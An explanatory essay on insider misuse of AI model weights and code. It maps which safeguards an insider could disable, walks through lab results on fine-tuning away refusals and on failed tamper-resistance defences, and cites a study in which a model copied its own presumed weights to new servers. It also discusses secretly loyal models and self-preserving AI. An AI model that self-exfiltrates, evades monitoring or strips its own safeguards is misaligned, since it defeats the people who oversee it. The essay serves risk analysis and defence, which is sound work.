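# Misuse of AI model weights and source code by a single insider

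## Weights, source code and the safeguards that depend on them

Insider misuse of an AI model occurs when someone with authorised access to a developer's systems or premises uses that access against the developer's rules. Insiders include employees, contractors, the staff of partner companies, and executives. Banks, intelligence agencies and software firms have long faced this problem, but it takes a particular form with AI because many of the safeguards that keep a powerful model from doing harm work only while few people can reach the model's weights and the source code around it. A single person who can reach them may be able to switch the safeguards off. Whether that person could also cause or hasten a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, depends on the files and programs involved and on who may change them.

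### A trained model is a file

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. They start out random. During training, software feeds the network text, images and other data, compares its output with the target, and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold everything the model has learned, from grammar to chemistry. They also hold its trained behaviours, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Developers instil those behaviours mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost, and anyone else who holds the weights can fine-tune them too.

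A trained model's weights are a very long list of numbers stored on disk. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, put the size of leading models in the terabytes, so a few portable drives can hold a model that was very expensive to produce. Copying the weights leaves the original untouched, so nothing goes missing that would alert the owner.

Someone who copies the weights also avoids the cost of developing the model. Building a leading model from scratch takes chips, data, engineers and accumulated know-how. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which a capable person might infer from the weights.

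RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's running chart of estimates up to July 2026. These figures leave out most of the spending, since developers run many experiments before the final run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training of models it released. In another Epoch AI study, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model.

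Running a finished model is far cheaper than training it because it takes far less arithmetic. AI models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while generating a token takes about two per weight. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating thirty trillion. A comparison in dollars gives a figure in the same range. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and at that rate GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. A 2026 forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spends only 11 to 17 cents on running them for every dollar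 customers pay for access, though it relies on guesses about the models' sizes.

Running a leading model at a useful speed takes a cluster of specialised chips, which a person can rent. The size of the file gives the developer some protection, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than a transfer of a few pages. RAND points out that most employees who work with a model don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that answers their queries without exposing the weights.

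### What the source code adds

Source code consists of the human-written programs that train the model, run it for users, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor what it does. Security researchers call the wider know-how about training and design "algorithmic insights". It exists in documents and people's heads as well as in programs.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of know-how with the loss of weights. Someone who steals a weight file can use the model at once. Know-how may be worth more over several generations of models, but only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to build them. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned of this technique before publication would have had no new model to run, but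 could have improved every model it trained from then on.

A lone insider therefore has less direct use for stolen code than for stolen weights. They could still pass it on, and Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The code matters more immediately, though, because it contains most of the safeguards.

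### Where each safeguard sits

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a model from doing or enabling harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal safeguards, which developers train into a model, from external ones, which operate around it once it is in use. Refusal training is the main internal safeguard. People write or rate sample answers, and fine-tuning shifts the weights until the model declines dangerous requests.

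The external safeguards are ordinary software and administrative procedures. A classifier, a separate model, checks users' inputs and the main model's replies, and blocks or flags the dangerous parts. Account checks verify users' identities and block people who have broken the rules. Logs record what the model did so that staff or monitoring software can look for problems. Shutdown controls let operators stop the model. What a person needs to defeat each safeguard depends on where it is in the system.

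| Safeguard | Where it sits | Access that would make it ineffective | On a copy outside the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Permission to fine-tune the model or replace its weights, or to use a variant without refusal training | Comes with the copy, until the holder trains it away |
| Classifiers | In separate models that the serving code calls | Permission to change that code or its settings, or an internal route to the model that bypasses them | Absent |
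| Account checks | In the account system in front of the model | Administrator rights over accounts, or staff access that skips the check | Absent |
| Logging and monitoring | In code, in stored records, and with the staff who read them | Rights to switch off or edit the logs, or to change what raises an alert | Absent |
| Shutdown controls | In the software and machines that run the model | Administrator rights over those machines, enough to disable the control or lock other operators out | Only whoever runs the new machines can stop the model |

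Refusal training is only as effective as the limits on who can change the weights. It is the only safeguard in the table that remains in a copy of the model, but whoever holds the copy can remove it with further training, as researchers have studied extensively in the laboratory. Developers can make a copy harder to misuse by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The holder then has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than just unlock it, though the filtering can also remove some useful abilities.

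External safeguards have a different weakness. A classifier might stop nearly every outsider who tries to trick the model but do nothing about an engineer whose requests never pass through it. The usual answer to the flaws of any single safeguard is to layer several, so that one holds if another fails, which Bengio and colleagues describe as defence-in-depth. Layering is sensible against a customer, but if someone runs the weights on other machines, the developer's classifiers, account checks, logs and shutdown controls all fail at once and for the same reason.

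External safeguards offer more protection while the weights stay on the developer's systems, where separate teams may control them. An engineer who can edit the classifier's settings, for example, may have no control over the logs. An insider working on those systems might have to defeat the safeguards one by one, whereas copying the weights elsewhere removes them all at once. Hardware could in principle prevent this by making the weights unusable anywhere else, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists a tamper-resistant module for weights as something that needs to be designed and built.

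### Use, alteration and copying

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a rogue insider might do with a model into misuse, malicious modification and exfiltration (copying weights or code out of the systems where they belong).

Misusing a model on the developer's own machines is the easiest option for an insider. Staff work with models before the public does. Anthropic, for example, had an early version of its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Developers also make "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety restrictions, to test what a model can do. An employee with the right account may therefore have an unrestricted model without breaking into anything. Because the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can still stop the misuse by closing the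 account or ending the job. It cannot take back instructions the person has already read or undo an attack the model has already carried out.

An insider who can alter the files could go further by fine-tuning the refusals out of a model in service, loosening a classifier's settings, or inserting a flaw into the code or data that will train the next model. The developer can again restore an earlier version, but only if someone notices the tampering and the backup predates it. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of training could compound over time and be hard to detect, since a corrupted model may help produce the data and tests for its successors.

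Exfiltration is the action that the developer cannot reverse. Closing accounts and restoring backups do not affect a copy on somebody else's machine. The same is true of open-weight models, which companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba deliberately release for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues state plainly that these models cannot be recalled. A hosting site can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved it can keep it and post it again. Theft is just as permanent, and it happens without the testing and preparation that a careful developer would do before a release.

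A stolen model may add less than expected to what anyone can already download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. A thief would gain a head start of about that length in that field, plus whatever lead the developer's unreleased models have over its public ones. This advantage would be real, but temporary if open-weight developers keep up.

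### A tool or an actor

Any of these actions can lead to serious harm in two ways. First, a person can use the model as a tool, for example to help make a biological weapon or to run a large cyberattack. This could be catastrophic, but it would not be a loss of control, because the person picks the target and decides when to stop. Second, a person can set the model running on its own, by releasing it on machines that nobody supervises or by instructing it to pursue some aim and resist interference. Only the second way leads directly to a loss of control.

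Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such an outcome: the AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that gives it the chance. Most of the worry about propensity concerns misalignment, in which a model acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. But a system could also undermine control because someone designs or instructs it to. That person might be motivated by malice, a belief that less human control over AI would be good, or a wish to free AI systems from restrictions out of emotional attachment to them. Nobody knows how common such people are or whether they could successfully direct a future system.

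An insider can supply the propensity through instructions or fine-tuning, and one with the right permissions can supply the surroundings by giving a model internet access, computing power and credentials. The capabilities depend on what the developer has built. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked them at the necessary level, in part because AI agents still failed at long tasks. That judgement is a poor guide to what an insider would find now, since it predates the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic held that model back from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

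The distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an actor is also less clear in practice than in definition. A person who uses a model to corrupt safety research, or who sells the weights to a group that takes no precautions, makes a later loss of control more likely without trying to cause one. Someone who turns off the monitoring for private purposes is relying on the model having no unwelcome goals of its own, because nobody would be left to notice if it did.

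A misuse that is reversible at first can become irreversible. If an insider instructs a model to act on its own while it still runs on the developer's machines, the developer can in principle stop it by closing an account. But the model might copy itself elsewhere first, and the developer cannot undo that exfiltration. In at least one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers the files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

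## The theoretical argument that one person is enough

In May 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay on how people might lose control of an AI system. Much of the earlier writing on the subject concerned accidents, in which a well-meaning developer gets a system's goals wrong. Bengio covered accidents too, but in the scenario he found simplest, one or a few people who want a catastrophe follow a recipe for dangerous AI that anyone could find. An insider at an AI company has access to a finished model, which is better than a recipe, but there are far fewer insiders than members of the public, so the chance that one of them wants a catastrophe is lower.

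### Bengio's premises

Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine that learns as well as a human does. The second is that such a machine would surpass humans, because a computer can read most of the internet, copy itself onto other computers and pool what the copies learn.

He draws three claims from these hypotheses:

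1. Someone could build a superintelligent system (one smarter than humans across the board) that pursues goals on its own. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, already produces systems that pursue goals less capably.
2. Such a system would be "potentially rogue", meaning that it could act in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people.
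3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue system as soon as researchers know how to build superintelligence, since nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee.

All three claims are about what could happen, and Bengio concedes that a rogue AI need not follow just because it is possible. He expects one because some people would want it. Hatred, psychosis and cults have always produced a few people who would kill as many others as they could, but they have lacked the means. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and its effects are local. An accessible recipe for rogue AI would give such people the means, and they would not need to know how to program one, because people can give these systems goals in ordinary language.

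Better safety research doesn't remove this risk. In a follow-up a month later, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio said he was quite confident that researchers could build a superhuman system that only answers questions and has no goals. But he added that someone could easily write a program that keeps asking the system what to do next and carries out its answers. Hobbyists had just done this to ChatGPT with a program called Auto-GPT. The design Bengio has since proposed as a safer path has the same weakness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it, and acknowledges that feeding its outputs and new observations back into it would turn it into an agent. The design's safety therefore depends on the people who control the code choosing not to do this.

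### From a public recipe to an insider

Bengio's later essays come closer to the insider's situation. One proposal for governing AI is to control the scarce, high-end chips that training requires. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio replied that this is not enough if the code and weights are not secure, because nobody needs those chips to use or fine-tune a finished model. An insider can therefore skip the hardest part of the 2023 argument, knowing how to build a superintelligence, if their employer has built one and they can reach the files.

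He later also included the few people who would welcome AI rule, and suggested in the same essay that they might give an AI the goal of self-preservation. A few months later, Bengio noted in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that an operator could specify such a goal as easily as people type a question into ChatGPT. Carelessness under commercial or military pressure could have the same result.

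The argument still depends on how capable the model is. In 2023 Bengio wrote that no AI system was yet powerful enough to carry out a genocidal instruction, and he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. An insider who steals a weaker model can do harm with it, but this argument is no reason to expect a loss of control.

### People who mean well

Hiring only decent people would not solve the problem, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows. The paper considers a group in which any member can take some action alone, everyone wants what is best for all, and each person judges the action's value with some error. A harmful action will happen if just one person, the most optimistic member, overestimates its value badly enough to take it, however sensible the average member is.

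In this model, the action has a true value V*, which is negative when it does more harm than good, and each person's estimate is V* plus a random error. The chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful action as worthwhile is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. With N people judging independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one will act is about 50%.

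Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had decided to keep it. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. An engineer who leaks a model's weights because the public deserves them, or because the company seems to be mistreating the model, could be just as sincere. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the action is irreversible, as copying weights is.

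They suggest that people in this position should be more cautious than they would be on their own judgement. In one version of the model, where most possible actions have a value near zero, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With four people able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 1, which is one standard deviation higher. Few people will do that calculation at work. An earlier draft, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a simpler rule, "comply in action, defy in thought": hold any opinion you like, but leave the decision to the group or to an existing institution. Multi-party authorisation, in which software refuses a sensitive command until a colleague approves it, enforces much the same rule, even on people who have never heard of the curse or would ignore it.

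The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this conclusion, arguing that acting without general consent does more good than harm. That may well be true of whistleblowing and invention, and a company that trained its staff never to act without approval would lose something. But an employee can report wrongdoing without taking the weights, and the overall benefits of unilateral action offer little reassurance when a single bad case could do very large and permanent harm.

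### How the odds grow with the number of people

The same formula works for misuse of any kind, whether from malice, greed, blackmail or bad judgement. If each of n people independently misuses their access with probability p in a given year, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p, the average employee's chance of misusing access in a given year, is 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 such employees, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 63%. With 50, it is about 5%, rising to 39% over ten years. Now suppose all 1,000 keep their access but need approval from a second person, who approves 5% of bad requests. Each employee's effective probability falls to 1 in 20,000, and the company's yearly chance falls to about 5%, the same as if only 50 employees had access without needing approval.

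These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured p for the staff of AI companies, and the results change a great deal with it:

| Yearly chance of misuse per person | 50 people | 1,000 people | 1,000 people, with a second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | over 99.9% | 39% |

The formula also assumes that people act independently, but colleagues often don't. Suppose nobody would misuse access in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps after a bitter dispute over company policy, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. Each person's average yearly risk is still 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance of at least one misuse among 1,000 people drops from 63% to about 10%, because all the misuse falls in the tenth year. About ten people would act in that year, and the approvers have lived through the same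 dispute. If they wrongly approve half of the bad requests, the approval rule lowers the yearly chance only from about 10% to 9.9%. For the same average risk, shared grievances mean fewer years with misuse, but they can make a second signature nearly useless in those years.

A determined insider can also choose whom to ask for approval. If they ask ten colleagues in turn, each with a 5% chance of agreeing, and nobody reports the refusals, they have a 40% chance of getting it. The company's yearly figure then rises from 5% back to 33%. An approval rule therefore works much better if refusals leave a record that somebody reads.

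Employees also rarely have equal access. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 employees each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse in a year, because they can reach very little, and ten administrators each have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of at least one misuse that year is about 18%. Removing all access from the 990 would only lower it to about 10%, so a company that has shortened its access list may have left the highest-risk people on it.

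Finally, not every attempt at misuse would lead to catastrophe. If only one attempt in ten gets past the company's other defences, the 63% falls to 9.5%, and if only one in a hundred does, it falls to 1%. The chance of a loss of control would be lower still, since most successful misuse would not cause one.

Bengio proposed a calculation of his own in the 2023 FAQ, as a poll for experts. It asks for four probabilities:

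- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone on Earth will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a risk of about 19%. Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor.

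Restricting access reduces the risk as much as Bengio's remark implies only if the motive is rare. If one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of a million people with access tries is 63%, and limiting access to 1,000 people reduces it to 0.1%. But if one person in a thousand would do something dangerous, a million people make it practically certain, and 1,000 people still leave a 63% chance. Restricting access to a company's staff therefore protects well against would-be mass murderers, but much less well against people who are greedy, reckless or convinced that they know best. The effect of restricting access also helps explain Bengio's warning, reported by Fortune (2026), that open models could prove more dangerous than Anthropic's closed Mythos.

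### What a lone insider would still lack

A person with a stolen model also needs computing power and skill. Bengio grants that fine-tuning takes technical expertise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. This is a good reason to worry less about the general public, but AI companies hire people for these skills, and an insider who misuses a model at work can also use the company's chips.

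Computing power is a more serious obstacle once someone has stolen the model. Bengio considers superhuman AI so dangerous partly because he expects one trained system to provide hundreds of thousands of instances that work without a break. A thief who rents enough chips for a few copies would lack that advantage. To run more, the rogue system would have to earn money, steal it or break into other people's machines, and someone could notice any of these.

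Bengio's 2024 essay gives two replies to the argument that if everyone has powerful AI, the good systems will outnumber the bad ones because there are more good people. The first is that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well. The second is that outnumbering the bad systems may not help if attack is easier than defence. For example, an attacker can develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because they might infect their own side, a risk that a rogue AI would not face.

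The second reply is persuasive for pathogens, but less so for attacks that defenders can patch and recover from. A stolen copy is also a weaker opponent than the system that most concerned Bengio in 2023, one built on a new discovery that put it far ahead of every other AI. When an insider copies a model, the developer still has the original, more chips to run it on and perhaps a better model in training, so well-defended institutions would at least start with an advantage.

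They would lose some of it if the insider had tampered with the original, because the AI they relied on for defence would be compromised. They would also need to have planned for a theft. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* argues that nearly all the defences proposed in an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assume that bad actors don't have the weights. This criticism is about open-weight models, but it applies equally to stolen ones.

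The remaining factor is motive. Most insiders who steal want money or a better job, and the prosecutions at AI companies so far fit that pattern. Suppose that 95% of misuse has one of these motives. In the example with 1,000 employees, the yearly chance that someone misuses access to cause serious harm then falls from 63% to about 5%, at no cost to the company.

Greed can still cause harm, however. When someone sells the weights, the buyer's staff could misuse them too. Bengio and colleagues also point out in their 2025 paper that some operators may knowingly run a self-preserving AI for profit because they think the gain is worth the risk. Such operators want to get rich and don't expect a catastrophe.

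### Fewer people, more power

All of this arithmetic supports keeping the access list short, but whoever remains on the list has a powerful AI that nobody else can use or check.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest case for this worry. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and clerks, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove that need. The paper describes three ways a small group could exploit this. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone while working for one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

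The head of an AI company is well placed for all three. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models internally, sketches a case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model and begin to use it for their own ends. Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells a more detailed story about a chief executive who wants to build secret loyalties into the company's models but lacks the expertise and is afraid to ask an engineer. He can do without one because he has an unmonitored model that never refuses and keeps no logs, and AI already does most of the company's software research.

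Nobody has documented such a plot at a real company, but the weakness these scenarios describe is ordinary. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on sabotage and secret loyalties, rates insider threats in general as moderately likely and says executives face weaker constraints than other insiders. They can often override security controls and justify unusual access. Junior researchers, by contrast, work directly on the training systems and attract less attention.

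The formula for the chance of at least one misuse holds p, each person's yearly chance of misuse, fixed however few people have access, so it leaves out any effect of exclusive access on p. If five people remain and each still has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the yearly chance of at least one misuse is 0.5%. If the power that comes with exclusive access raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the total is 4.9%, the same as for 50 people at 1 in 1,000 each. The harm from a single misuse may also be greater, because fewer people outside the group have the means to resist.

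A coup of this kind could also lead to a loss of control over the AI, because replacing everyone who might refuse an order also removes the people who might notice that the AI has begun to pursue its own aims.

One answer is to give everyone the weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the choice to one between free yeomen and corporate serfs, but admits that open weights make gatekeeping impossible. By the arithmetic above, that is very dangerous once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio also rejects the opposite extreme, a world government that watches every citizen, because he expects it to care more about keeping its power than about preventing rogue AI.

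His own proposal separates the power to act from the power to inspect. The 2024 essay suggests that AI companies should have governing bodies that represent many interests, and that trusted outside researchers should be able to examine the code under technical controls that stop them from taking it away. The 2023 FAQ adds that a committee, not one person, should decide what to ask of a system far ahead of its rivals. Very few people, or none, might then be able to copy or alter a model alone, while many more could see what was happening and object. Bostrom and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that anyone with a veto can also block something good, as permanent members of the UN Security Council regularly do. A company can limit this problem by requiring one or two approvals instead of everyone's. But the chief executive must not be able to dismiss approvers for refusing, or the rule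 will not bind the insider with the most power to abuse the model.

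## Laboratory experiments on removing and hardening safeguards

The theoretical argument assumes that a person who can change a model's weights can also remove its refusals. Researchers have tested this assumption since 2023, and the results support it well. Most of their experiments use open-weight models, because any laboratory can download one. An insider with permission to alter a closed model's weights can change it in the same ways, so the results apply more directly to that insider than to an ordinary customer.

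### Removing refusal training

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that they had undone the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's open-weight model and reduced its refusals of harmful requests to about 1%.

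Safeguards were little harder to remove in 2026 than three years earlier. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered dangerous requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models scored above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

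The condition about general ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition and maximised harmful answers, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with harmful requests but be much less capable. Avoiding this takes some trial and error, which is a small obstacle for people who fine-tune models for a living. An insider who can already use a "helpful-only" variant doesn't need to tamper with the model at all.

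In the same experiments, fine-tuning on harmless material also made models more willing to answer dangerous requests, though much less than a deliberate attack did. This gives a malicious insider some cover, because a weakened safeguard doesn't prove that anyone meant to weaken it.

Refusals are easy to remove because the training that adds them mainly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. The model acquires most of that knowledge earlier, in the first and longest phase of training, from an enormous amount of text. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen still has the biology it learned then. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath. A little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper, without the attacker having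 to teach the model anything new.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

How dangerous a model is without refusals depends on its abilities. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it examined how capable a determined adversary could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and how far that would exceed what people could already get elsewhere. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then took the role of this adversary, using OpenAI's own training software.

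The researchers brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at the subject. They compared it with a version of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, that had also had its refusals removed. The altered gpt-oss narrowly beat o3 on one of the four in-house biology tests and lost on the other three. The two scored about the same on a further set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

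The altered model was generally slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the team didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way.

The extra training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches caused the failures more than gaps in security knowledge did.

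OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which seems fair for that model at that time. But this conclusion depended on the model's limited abilities, since its refusals had been easy to remove. An insider would be more likely to take the company's best model than one it was about to release. The cybersecurity result in particular cannot be applied to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

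Wallace and colleagues also didn't test self-improvement, a model's capacity to speed up AI research, which is the third of three areas of severe risk that OpenAI tracks and the ability most relevant to a loss of control. They reasoned that gpt-oss was nowhere near the threshold and that a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

Still, this is the published experiment closest to an insider's situation, because the team had the software, in-house data and skills of OpenAI's staff, which outsiders mostly lack. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public sign that the main open-weight developers rigorously test what their models can do once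 the safeguards are removed.

### Hardening a finished model

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Ordinary refusal training fails after a handful of steps.

The best-known attempt to do better is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works by rehearsing the attack. The developer first applies a conventional safeguard that scrambles the model's internal handling of a dangerous subject. The software then simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this hundreds of times with varied attacks. Formally, it looks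 for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L₁ is large when the attacked model has recovered what the safeguard was meant to suppress. L₂ is large when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and the two λs set how much each goal counts. The second term is necessary because overwriting the model with noise would otherwise give perfect tamper resistance.

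Tamirisa and colleagues tried TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and attacked it in 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps each. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity questions, before attack | Biosecurity questions, after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
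| No defence | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Best of the earlier methods after attack | 66% | 30% | 61% |
| TAR | 55% | 28% | 35% |

The earlier method seemed as good as TAR until somebody attacked it. TAR held up better, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 percentage points, a loss that a company would find hard to accept in a product. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, prompts designed to get around the refusals worked 64% of the time against TAR, compared with 73% against the ordinary model.

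Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested these claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, whose designers had reported that a model protected by it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The team mostly used attacks that each defence's designers had said it could withstand. For RepNoise, they used the same model, software and settings, but varied the attack randomly between runs, which the original test had not done. That alone could make the defence fail, and TAR had the same weakness. Running the same attack with different software, or slightly changing how the test questions were presented, could also alter the results drastically. The team concluded that methods said to make a model "unlearn" information often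 leave it easy to recover.

They compare the problem to rating a safe. A common burglary rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A defence for a model could honestly be given a similarly limited rating, but someone who holds the weights can choose their tools and take as long as they like.

The claimed resistance of TAR has since fallen from up to 5,000 steps, the figure Qi and colleagues cite, to hundreds in the revised paper. Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field, where designers report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but outside testers get through the best of them in several hundred steps.

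Newer defences have done no better. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by 0.04 or less compared with no defence. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored about as well as guessing on the general test, yet attackers could still raise their average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes two attacks that need no fine-tuning and very little computing. They raised the success rate against recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

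Hardening helped against a deliberately weakened attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. In the best case, a defence that Hossain and colleagues had tuned for the purpose cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful against accidents, or against customers whose fine-tuning the company restricts. It would help against an insider only if the company also restricted what the insider could do to the weights.

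### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model trained to refuse still holds dangerous knowledge, a developer could try never teaching it that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch to test this. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One group of models was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software searched the text for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every such document, 8–9% of the total. A gentler filter, used in the last phase of training, passed them to a classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

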